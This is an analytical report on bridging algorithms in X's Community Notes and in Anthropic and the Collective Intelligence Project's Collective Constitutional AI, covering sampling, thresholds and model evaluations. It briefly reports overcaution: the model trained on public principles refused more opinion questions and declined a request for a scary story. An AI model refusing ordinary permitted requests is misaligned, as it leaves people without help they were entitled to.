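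The axis usually matched the divide between left and right. On an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the average over the 13 countries was 0.81, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In the United States, about 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and about 95 percent of notes on posts by Democrats had a positive one. The match was incomplete in some countries, especially Japan and Brazil, where the axis also followed attitudes to elites and institutions. This is consistent with the idea that a single axis can mix two disagreements, but it does not identify the second axis that Andreou and Sirivianos found.

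The axis therefore captures a real political divide in all these countries. For the same reason, notes on subjects that split people along this divide are less likely to be published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Share of election notes published | Share of all notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
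| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the share published was 39 percent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates polarising content by design, because it publishes notes based on agreement rather than accuracy. The comparison supports the claim that polarising content is under-moderated, but it does not show how many accurate notes X withheld. Election notes might be less accurate on average, or contain more argument and less evidence, which publication rates don't measure.

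The rule can leave a plainly false claim uncorrected. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, a rumour spread on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, about fifty notes tried to correct it, and none reached the required agreement.

### A small core of volunteers

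The model needs raters on both sides, and it depends heavily on a few of them. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to 1, when one person contributes everything. Andreou and Sirivianos calculated a Gini of 0.718 for ratings per rater. The most active 1 percent of raters supplied 23.1 percent of the ratings, and the most active 10 percent supplied 61.5 percent. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found a Gini of 0.78 in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, which did not exclude people with only a few ratings.

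Nudo and colleagues also estimated raters' politics from how they rated notes on posts by Republican and Democratic accounts. The most active tenth of raters were more sharply divided than less active raters and leaned towards the Republicans, while raters as a whole leaned slightly towards the Democrats.

A divided core need not be a defect in a bridging system, because agreement between committed opponents is stronger evidence of a bridge than agreement between people whose views are unknown. Occasional raters are a bigger problem, because the model's penalties pull anyone with few ratings towards zero on the axis. If the one-sided raters in the earlier example had estimated positions of +0.5 instead of +1, their praise would raise the note's intercept to 0.22 instead of 0.08. A committed partisan who has rated few notes can therefore count as fairly neutral, although X's other checks on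 raters may limit this effect.

Dependence on a small core of raters makes the results fragile. Nudo and colleagues reran X's published code without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3 percent) lost their published status. Removing the top 10,000, about 0.8 percent of all raters, changed far more. Of all the notes rated unhelpful before or after this removal, only 69 percent were rated unhelpful both times. These experiments don't separate the effect of the raters' opinions from the effect of losing so many ratings at once. They also let the software rescore old notes whose status X would normally lock, so the live system would probably change less.

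Volunteers also decide which notes there are to rate, and they tend to write notes that suit their own side. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2 percent of notes fell on the same side of the first axis as their author, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Authors' positions also correlated with their notes' positions on the second axis, though less strongly (0.358, compared with 0.538 on the first). Part of this pattern may arise because people write and rate notes on the same subjects.

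X lets people write notes only after their ratings have matched the final outcome often enough. New contributors must earn a score of at least 5 by rating notes as helpful or unhelpful before the notes receive that status. This rewards people who can recognise a successful note, but it also selects authors who have tended to agree with the system's decisions.

Few notes are rated helpful, and writers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025. The share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent in late 2024. Subjects on which raters cannot agree may therefore have fewer notes written about them, as well as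 a smaller share of those notes published.

### Languages with few raters

Notes in Greek are published less often than average, apparently because they get few ratings rather than because the rule works against Greek speakers. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed were in Greek script, and X had published 7.76 percent of them, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, about half the worldwide median of 37, and notes with few ratings rarely get published in any language.

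To separate the two explanations, Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into bands by number of ratings and found the Greek publication rate in each band. They averaged these rates, weighted by the worldwide share of notes in each band. They estimated that X would publish 11.68 percent of Greek notes (uncertainty range 9.96 to 13.50) if those notes attracted as many ratings as notes elsewhere, so the Greek disadvantage disappeared.

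The average combines opposite results. Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings were published less often than other notes with similar numbers of ratings, while Greek notes with 100 to 499 ratings were published much more often (30.7 percent, compared with 17.7 percent). Only 254 Greek notes had 100 to 499 ratings, but they contribute a good deal to the adjusted figure.

Small languages do not all have the same problem.

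| Script or language | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, with ratings per note held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

Korean had fewer notes than Greek, but its publication rate was above average even before adjusting for the number of ratings. Hindi's rate stayed below average after the adjustment, so a shortage of ratings does not fully explain its low rate. Andreou and Sirivianos could not separate the effects of language from those of subject and of who the raters were. The adjustment is also imperfect because a note can receive more ratings as a result of being published.

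These rates leave out posts that never received a note. For Greek, the small number of notes may matter more than the share published, since a rate of 7.76 percent on 1,921 notes means only 149 were published in more than five years.

### Telling a missing axis from missing raters

Holding the number of ratings constant helps separate failures caused by low turnout from other failures. It removes the Greek gap but not the gap on the second axis, which is still about sixfold among notes with at least 100 ratings. It can't show whether the raters came from all sides, since a note could have hundreds of ratings but none from people who distrust institutions.

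A general shortage of raters is also unlikely to explain the election results. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that political posts made up 65.2 percent of posts with notes but attracted 76.6 percent of ratings. However, they did not report the election rates with ratings per note held constant.

Turnout can also fall short before anyone rates a note. X lets users request notes on posts, but contributors proposed notes for only 12.5 percent of the posts with requests. Many of the others may not have needed one, since nearly four-fifths of all posts with requests had a request from only one user.

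Counts of uncorrected posts can't distinguish these failures. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* examined 894 posts that fact-checkers had found false or misleading around the 2024 European elections. Only 11.7 percent carried a note or another warning label, and 68.8 percent showed no sign of any action. Some of the unmarked posts may have had no proposed note, while others may have had notes that received too few ratings or that raters disagreed on.

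Recruiting Greek-speaking raters would address the shortage that Andreou and Sirivianos measured. A second axis would let X see when only people who trust institutions approve of a note, but it would not make other raters approve of it. In the Los Angeles case, raters disagreed about facts that anyone could check, so neither change would necessarily have got a correction published. As long as X requires agreement across a divide, one side can block an accurate note by refusing to rate it helpful.

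## Why did Collective Constitutional AI recruit a representative sample?

Community Notes relies on people who apply to rate notes. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, instead hired a survey company to find about 1,000 adults who resembled the US population on four traits. They asked these adults to propose rules for a chatbot, then used Polis to find rules supported by both of the opinion groups it identified.

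The rules were meant for a constitution, the list of principles used in Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. During training, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new model learns from these choices.

Anthropic's employees had compiled the constitution for its model Claude, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In its October 2023 announcement of *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values, and said it wanted principles from many people outside the company. CIP had been experimenting with public consultations on AI since earlier that year, and considered written principles easier for the public to understand and influence than other training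 methods. Many kinds of outsiders could have met these aims, so they don't fully explain why the team recruited a representative sample.

### The reason the team gave

The team considered advertising on social media, publishing opinion articles and contacting people in its own networks. It also considered snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know, starting with AI affinity groups such as Black in AI, LatinX in AI and Women in Machine Learning.

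After discussing the options, the team chose a representative US sample as a "reasonable and manageable first step", while recognising that it was small and not globally representative. The later paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, adds that the team focused on the United States partly because several members lived there and knew the country. Anthropic's December 2023 policy memo on *Collective Constitutional AI* lists the choice of participants among the things that future projects could change.

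The team did not say what was wrong with each alternative, but advertisements and opinion articles would probably have attracted mostly people already interested in AI. The team's own networks probably included many people who worked in the field, so recruiting through them would have defeated the purpose of looking beyond developers.

The case against the affinity groups is weaker. Their members might have known more than most people about how AI systems can harm minorities, and Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who suffer disproportionate harm are well placed to recognise it. A national sample includes such people only roughly in proportion to their numbers, so the team gave up some of this experience to cover the population more broadly.

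### Reasons one can infer from the paper

Huang and colleagues also argue that a project should define whose preferences it is collecting instead of implying that those preferences are universal, because people in different places and circumstances want different things from AI. This argument favours a representative sample, although they don't present it as a reason for choosing one. Organisers can't match a sample to a population without first naming the population, but they can hold an open call without deciding whom the participants are supposed to represent.

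The paper also appeals to procedural fairness. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that principles for AI should come from a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, so that people may accept the result even if they disagree with some of the principles. Huang and colleagues offer their method as one possible approach, since all participants can express their views and vote on equal terms. But this equality covers only people who have joined, and participants in an open Polis conversation have it too. Fairness is a reason for representative recruitment only if it also applies to people's chances of taking part.

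A representative sample also suited the experiment's main comparison. The team planned to train one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and to attribute any differences between the models to their constitutions. If the participants had all been AI enthusiasts, their enthusiasm might have made the public constitution differ from Anthropic's, and the comparison would have revealed little about the general public.

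None of these reasons concerns bridging, and the team did not connect its recruitment to the group-aware consensus (GAC) score. It considered two other platforms, Remesh and All Our Ideas, and built a prototype with All Our Ideas that it abandoned at the last minute. All Our Ideas asks participants to choose between pairs of ideas and does not sort participants into opinion groups, so the exercise nearly had no inferred groups.

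The team preferred Polis largely because both organisations already knew its developers. Anthropic had worked with them on *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Ganguli, Megill and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether Claude could help run Polis conversations and summarise their results. The team therefore chose its participants and its grouping method for unrelated reasons.

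### Recruitment and screening

The team hired the survey company PureSpectrum because it had experience with academic and policy research and had worked with the team before. The team wanted the sample to match the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. It did not include race because it relied on PureSpectrum's demographic tools, which did not allow for it. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which lists the finished principles, describes the sample more cautiously as "roughly representative".

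People also had to pass two multiple-choice screening questions. One asked which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and the other asked what kinds of news article they had read in the past four months. Generative AI appeared among options such as the economy, TikTok and music, which made the qualifying answer harder to guess. The team invited only people who chose generative AI both times. (The main text of the paper describes the filter more loosely, as having read about the subject or discussed it, but the appendix and the announcement both give the stricter rule.)

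The team added the screening questions after pilot participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. One submission began "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one" and went on to mention a vacation. Huang and colleagues had tried other ways of teaching participants about the subject, but the problems continued. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much because 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. The filter was stricter than that, however, since it required participants to have both read about generative AI and discussed it.

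### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants saw a page headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", which told them that their votes would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. They could finish after voting on 40 rules. Before adding a rule of their own, they had to vote on at least 30, or on all of them if fewer were available. The team added this requirement to the standard Polis interface, and it helped reduce duplicates and nonsense.

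The team opened the conversation with 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without them had often proposed out-of-scope rules. Seven seeds drew on Anthropic's constitution. The team wrote the others to cover a range of views, including some it marked as potentially controversial.

Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, because participants added so many other statements and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But at least nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in the finished constitution, including those on torture, threatening behaviour and universal human rights. Participants proposed similar rules on some of these subjects, such as avoiding harm, so several of the nine principles would probably have appeared without a seed.

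The team counted 1,127 submitted statements, of which 275 (24 percent) remained after moderation. That share was lower than in Gelauff's collection of Polis conversations but well above the share in the Demos conversation in Britain.

CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance. It removed those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, as well as requests that could not be met through a constitution. For example, it rejected a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not report anything. Where possible, moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about the AI and its users.

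### How many people cast the votes?

The published totals are slightly inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report 1,002 participants, 38,252 votes and an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 divided by 1,002 is about 38. An average of 34 would require roughly 1,125 voters (1,109 to 1,141, allowing for rounding). Polis found two opinion groups, and the paper's figure shows 708 members in one and 386 in the other, for a total of 1,094 people.

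The most likely explanation is that the figures come from different stages of the work. Anthropic's announcement says its picture of the Polis groups shows the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants and comments. Polis also counts voters separately from group members. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* describes a summary table with the number of voters and a separate table with each participant's group. Some voters may have cast too few votes for Polis to assign them to a group.

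| Number of people | Where it comes from | Whom it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,125 | 38,252 votes divided by the reported average of 34 | Everyone who voted, before the team removed anyone |
| 1,094 | The two groups added together | Everyone whom Polis placed in a group, also before removals |
| 1,002 | The reported sample | The participants who remained |

If this is right, the team removed about one voter in nine. Neither average would then describe the final sample, because 34 includes people the team later removed, and 38 counts those people's votes but divides the total by only the people who stayed. A simpler possibility is that the reported 34 is votes per statement with the wrong label, since dividing the 38,252 votes by the 1,127 submitted statements also gives 34.

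Both averages are below the 40 votes after which participants could finish, so some people must have stopped early or run out of statements. The first participants might have run out because they had only 21 seed statements to vote on.

### A threshold set by Anthropic's own constitution

The 275 statements had GAC scores from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The team also calculated a polarisation index for each statement, equal to 1 minus the gap between the shares of votes that agreed and disagreed. The median index was 0.25, the value for a statement with 80 percent agreement, 5 percent disagreement and 15 percent passes. The index ignores the groups, and it is low whenever votes fall mostly on one side, even if nearly everyone rejects the statement.

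The team chose how many public statements to keep by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, whose 58 principles contained 95 distinct ideas by the team's count. Two people independently broke the public statements down into ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The team then took statements from highest to lowest GAC until it had 95 ideas from the public, which resulted in a GAC threshold of 0.723.

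The team matched the two constitutions in this way because it knew that its training method worked with a constitution of that length and density, and because similar documents would make the two models easier to compare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point. They could have matched the 58 principles instead of the 95 ideas, or kept every statement and given those with a higher GAC more weight in training. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the threshold for including the public's statements would have been lower, even with the same votes.

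The threshold was still high. If both groups agreed with a statement at the same rate, that rate had to be at least 85 percent for it to pass. Even if one group agreed unanimously, the other had to reach 72.3 percent. The median statement scored below the threshold, so fewer than half of the 275 statements passed.

A majority was not enough for a statement to be selected, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants would govern. With groups of 708 and 386, a statement supported by 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller would have had 76 percent support overall, but its GAC would have been 0.38, far below the threshold. The paper is right that people who voted against a principle would still be subject to it.

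### A pair that failed, and the final wording

Huang and colleagues give two opposing statements as examples that failed for lack of consensus across the groups. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. Both were seed statements from the team, which had marked them as potentially controversial. Because neither passed, the public constitution contains no rule for choosing between individual liberty and the common good, and the model has to resolve such conflicts without one.

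Other statements failed because too few people overall agreed with them. These included proposals that AI should have emotion, should not give advice and should be an ordained minister. A low GAC alone does not show whether the groups were split or too few people agreed overall. For example, a GAC of 0.38 can result from 95 percent agreement in one group and 40 percent in the other, or from about 62 percent in both.

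Three people independently looked for overlap among the selected statements, then agreed on how to combine them. For example, they merged three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. The team also turned each statement into an instruction for the grader model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

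Removing duplicates prevented an idea from gaining extra weight just because several people had submitted it independently. But the team recognised that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and said it was unsure whether it had made the right choice.

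## What did the representative sample fix, and what did it leave open?

Representative recruitment kept people with a special interest in AI from dominating Collective Constitutional AI. PureSpectrum chose whom to invite, so the team's contacts and participants' friends had no advantage in getting invited.

The quotas also kept age, gender, income and geography roughly in proportion. In Austria's open conversations on climate policy, more than half of the users were in Vienna, and a geographic quota prevents such an imbalance. Anthropic released anonymised demographic data, so outsiders can check how well the sample matches the population.

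These proportions affect a bridging score less directly than they affect an opinion poll. Group-aware consensus (GAC) does not depend on the sizes of the clusters, so the traits affect the score only by changing the map and the agreement rates within each cluster. If older people liked a statement less and the sample had too few of them, measured agreement would be too high in every cluster they belonged to. The age quota guards against that error, but the team did not control for other traits.

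### Who was still missing?

The team did not match the sample on race. In the American dialogues on AI assistants, the share of Hispanic participants was 12 percentage points below the census figure. The resulting error in an agreement rate equals the shortfall multiplied by the difference in agreement between the missing people and everyone else.

Suppose Collective Constitutional AI had the same shortfall, and 60 percent of Hispanic participants and 90 percent of the others agreed with a statement. The measured agreement rate would be 87.9 percent instead of 84.3, a difference of 0.12 × 30 = 3.6 points. If both clusters had this mix of people, the GAC would be 0.77 instead of 0.71, and the statement would pass the 0.723 threshold when it should have failed.

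The screening for familiarity with generative AI probably narrowed the sample more. Huang and colleagues defended it by noting that 58 percent of Americans knew of ChatGPT by March 2023, but that leaves out about two in five adults. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), the source of the figure, also reports that awareness was higher among people with more education and higher incomes. According to the news site Mezha, 79 percent of people with a postgraduate degree had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 41 percent of those with a high school education or less.

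A person with a postgraduate degree was therefore almost twice as likely to meet even the loosest version of the requirement, and the team had no quota for education. The income quota would have kept enough poorer people in the sample, but only those who followed news about AI.

The filter also required more than awareness. In March 2023, only 18 percent of adults had heard a lot about ChatGPT and, according to TechSpot, only 14 percent had ever used it. Awareness had probably risen by the time the team recruited participants later that year.

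The defence also depends on whether people who follow AI think differently about it. A later survey of almost 52,000 Americans, conducted in late 2025, gives some evidence (Anthropic, 2026, *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*). Of those who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of people who did not use it at all. The gap was also 16 points for worry about becoming mentally dependent on AI.

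Suppose 90 percent of the people who passed the filter agreed with a principle, and agreement among the excluded 42 percent was 16 points lower. Overall agreement would be 83 percent. If the rates were the same in both clusters, the GAC would fall from 0.81 to 0.69, below the threshold.

Yet the same survey found that people who used AI daily both at work and at home had nearly the same views as the public on what the government should regulate. The filter may therefore have mattered little for general rules such as honesty, and more for principles about AI's risks or people's reliance on it.

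The team wanted the filter to keep out off-topic statements, but the people it excluded could neither write statements nor vote. Someone who cannot draft a rule for a chatbot may still have an opinion about one someone else wrote. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more education about what the systems can do.

People outside the United States had no vote either, and the public constitution may reflect that. Four of the 58 principles in Anthropic's own constitution are about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The team included a seed statement about respect for non-Western perspectives, but the public constitution has no such principle, nor any recognisable version of the seeds on marginalised communities and historical injustices. Americans might have rejected these statements for many reasons, and people elsewhere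 might have rejected them too. But when a statement mainly concerns people outside the sample, its adoption depends on participants' goodwill towards them.

Finally, the quotas could not correct for attitudes that distinguish people who join survey panels from people who don't.

### Agreement between clusters is not agreement between parties

The team published no results by party, race or income, so the high GAC scores show that the two vote-based clusters agreed, but not whether Democrats and Republicans did.

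Suppose a statement barely passed, with 85 percent agreement in each cluster and therefore 85 percent overall. If 30 percent of participants were Republicans, as few as half of them might have agreed. A racial minority that made up 15 percent of participants could have rejected the statement unanimously. Although nothing suggests that they occurred, these are the most extreme cases the scores allow.

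Even so, *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides". It bases this on the GAC scores and the polarisation index, neither of which is evidence about parties. The suggestion may still be right. In the dialogues on AI assistants, all three policies had majority support in every party. In Anthropic's survey, 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Worry about job losses was nearly equal, at 67 and 62 percent. These results make broad agreement on an AI constitution more plausible, but they concern different questions.

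Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for not using the demographic data. The first was privacy. They recorded no names, identified participants by a random number, and decided that a demographic breakdown was not essential enough to justify the risk. They also did not want to present participants as speaking for demographic groups, or to make claims about how those groups differ.

Both reasons have some merit. A breakdown by several traits can identify individuals in a sample of 1,002, and a handful of people from a small minority cannot represent everyone in it. But the organisers could have reduced the privacy risk by publishing only totals for large categories, such as broad income bands. Without a breakdown, nobody can see whether a group objected. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such an analysis might greatly help reduce bias and ensure that marginalised people are adequately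 represented.

### How firm was the cut-off?

If agreement was equal across groups, the threshold of 0.723 required about 85 percent agreement in each of the two groups. It would have required 90 percent with three groups, 92 percent with four and 94 percent with five.

However, more groups would not necessarily have made the constitution shorter, because the team stopped at 95 ideas rather than at a fixed score. Most scores would have fallen, which would have lowered the threshold, but the 95 ideas might have been different.

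Sampling error could also have changed the selection. The 38,252 votes work out at about 139 for each of the 275 statements, or 70 per group if the groups cast equal numbers of votes. If n₁ and n₂ members of the groups vote on a statement, and their true agreement rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the GAC is approximately

√[p₂² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₁² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For two rates of 0.85 and 70 votes in each group, the standard error is 0.85 × √(2 × 0.1275/70) ≈ 0.05. The true value for a statement with a measured GAC of 0.72 could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.82. The error would be slightly larger if votes were divided in proportion to the published group sizes of 708 and 386.

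A single vote could also decide whether a statement passed. Suppose 60 of 70 voters in each group agree with a statement. With the correction in the original Polis formula, each group's agreement rate is 61/72 and the GAC is 0.718, so the statement fails. If one person in either group switches from disagree to agree, the GAC rises to 0.730 and the statement passes.

Statements some distance from the threshold could also end up on the wrong side. Ignoring the correction, a statement with a true GAC of 0.77 would fail about one time in six, and one with a true GAC of 0.67 would pass about as often. Many statements were probably in this range, because the median score was 0.70, less than half a standard error below the threshold.

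The error is larger for statements that received fewer votes. It would be about 0.08 with 30 votes from each group and 0.03 with 200. These calculations treat each group's voters as a random draw and the groups as fixed. Another 1,002 people might have divided into groups differently, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The constitution's main ideas are more secure than this suggests, because participants often expressed the same idea in several statements. The team found ten selected statements about objectivity and thirteen about accuracy and honesty. If one of these had narrowly failed, its idea would still have entered the constitution through the others. An idea that only one person proposed would have been left out if its statement had failed. "Choose the response that is least scary" probably came from a single submission, because it does not appear among the merged statements.

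### Decisions that stayed with the organisers

Better recruitment could not make moderation more representative, because CIP, rather than the participants, decided which statements to remove. For example, CIP removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. In its account of *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic describes the removal as a subjective judgement with which reasonable people could disagree.

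Merging also changed how much weight ideas received. The ten statements about objectivity became four principles, and the three about kindness became one. Huang and colleagues gave every finished principle equal weight, although they recognised that people probably considered some more important than others. "Choose the response that is more convenient" therefore counted as much as the principle against threatening humanity. Participants could not express such priorities, because agreeing with a statement does not show how much someone cares about it.

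A perfectly representative sample would have changed the votes but still left the organisers to moderate, merge and choose where to stop.

### What can the two models show?

The team trained the public model and the standard model in the same way, with the same human feedback data and random seeds, except that the standard model's constitution used Anthropic's principles. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model of the time. Huang and colleagues compared them on tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and political opinion. They also asked paid raters to talk to two models at once and choose the better response. From these choices, they calculated each model's Elo score, which measures how often it is preferred, with Claude Instant 1.2 set at zero.

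| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge questions (MMLU), correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

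The models were about equally capable. Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as only just statistically significant. With a difference of that size, raters would prefer the standard model in about 53 percent of direct comparisons.

The clearest difference was in bias, as measured by BBQ, which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and tests whether a model relies on a stereotype instead. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. It was largest for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's principle on people with disabilities may explain the difference for disability. No principle mentions physical appearance, so the difference there needs another explanation.

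OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The model trained on the public's principles scored lower, resembling every political group slightly less. It more often refused to answer, usually saying that it did not want to give subjective opinions, and few people's survey answers resemble a refusal. Huang and colleagues believe these refusals explain the lower scores.

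The explanation is plausible because participants had asked for a balanced and objective chatbot, not one that shared their opinions, so OpinionQA is a poor test of whether the model met their request. Both models also resembled liberals slightly more than conservatives. The representative sample did not remove this tilt, but both models had the same earlier training, whose effects new principles would not necessarily have overcome.

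Individual responses suggest that some principles had an effect. The public model declined a request for a very scary story about death, while the standard model wrote one. If the single statement behind the "least scary" principle had scored near the threshold, a few votes might have decided whether the model would write such a story. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained that it was real, while the standard model said it had no view. Two team members designed the prompts to bring out differences, so the examples cannot show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

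None of the tests directly measured how closely the public model followed its constitution. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. Anthropic also thinks training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

Even the bias result doesn't show whether the choice of sample mattered. The experiment compared principles from the public with principles from Anthropic, and the two lists also differed in length, style and repetition. The team didn't train a model on principles from a self-selected sample. Volunteers might well have asked for honesty and objectivity too, and a model trained on their principles could have had equally low bias scores. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* presents the public model's performance as pointing towards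 a more democratic kind of alignment. The results show that public input is workable, but they don't show that it had to come from a representative sample.

### How later exercises chose people and groups

OpenAI sought participants from more countries but did not divide them into opinion groups. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to help revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants had to be able to read English, which OpenAI lists as a source of selection bias. Each person ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

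About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of 37 in each of the other 18 countries. If 85 percent of 37 people agreed with a statement, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, so a bridging score across all the countries would have been very imprecise. OpenAI looked instead for preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements to future research. A preference could therefore count as shared even if most participants from one country rejected it. As with Anthropic's exercise, OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to adopt.

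Meta's researchers recruited larger national samples and defined the disagreements in advance. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two dimensions from earlier research on values around the world, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. For each prompt, participants chose among responses written to represent both ends of a dimension, a balanced response and a language model's default response.

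A representative sample is not enough if the available answers are too alike. People surveyed in every country varied widely in the values they preferred, but the English responses of 21 language models nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a model's four responses to a prompt included none with traditional values, or none that emphasised security. A representative panel choosing among those four could not have revealed a preference for the missing kind. Collective Constitutional AI had less of this problem because participants could write their own statements.

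The researchers then asked a model to produce four responses that represented different values, and used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. They balanced its annotators on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries.

Anthropic's 2026 survey corrected two gaps in its earlier sample. YouGov set quotas for race and education as well as age and gender within each state, and interviewed people who did not use AI. Anthropic also reported results by party. The survey covered hopes, fears and regulation, but not principles for training a model.

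| Exercise | Participants | Traits matched or balanced | How organisers looked at disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | About 1,000 US adults | Age, gender, income, geography | Two clusters inferred from votes |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | A spread of ages, genders, races, education and AI use, without stated quotas | Looked for preferences shared across the crowd |
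| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 people in five countries | Age, gender, education, region, and race in the United States | Value dimensions fixed in advance |
| Survey by Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | State, age, gender, education, race | Results by party, education and AI use |

Anthropic had also interviewed 81,000 Claude users around the world. Job losses and mental dependence on AI were among the main fears in both the interviews and the national survey, so the choice of sample may have mattered little for these broad concerns. But the two studies covered different countries and asked their questions differently.

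Bridging scores are still used to develop AI rules. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, 2024) used collective dialogues and bridging-based ranking to find objectives for how models should discuss mental health, and experts then wrote the detailed rules. The paper reports that at least 96 percent of the US public supported the objectives, give or take 2 points. With support that high, a large group is unlikely to have objected, but a small one could have.

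Other researchers now use the public constitution from 2023 as a measure of what Americans want. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used ratings from PRISM, an existing dataset of people's preferences among chatbot responses, and aimed to make the mix of raters resemble the US adult population. It then judged the resulting models by how well their answers fitted the constitution's 75 principles, partly because these came from a representative US sample. A model that scores well fits the principles of a sample that the 2023 team had not matched on race and had limited to people familiar with AI.

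Some tests of new constitutions use far fewer people. For *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 participants from the paid panel Prolific said which of two constitutions they would prefer for governing AI for the US population. Even with a random sample of that size, a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes recording disagreements in the constitution. Each provision would be labelled settled, contested or underdetermined. The opposing statements on individual liberty and the common good, which both failed in 2023, could then have gone into the constitution as a contested question.

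## How can a result be made less dependent on the sample and the grouping?

A convener can recruit differently, adjust the votes afterwards, test the result under other groupings, or select statements by a rule that doesn't use groups. These methods correct different errors, so a process may need more than one.

### Drawing participants by lottery

Citizens' assemblies invite people by lottery, so those with a special interest in the subject are no more likely to be invited than anyone else. The assemblies typically resemble the wider population on traits such as gender, race, education and geography, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using assemblies to decide how companies may use personal data. To get this resemblance, organisers can sort the people who accept the invitation into categories, called strata, and draw a set number from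 each.

Stratified sampling can prevent a group from being underrepresented by chance. If a tenth of a town's residents live in an outlying district, a simple random draw of 100 people would give the district four places or fewer about one time in 40. A stratified draw can give it ten places every time.

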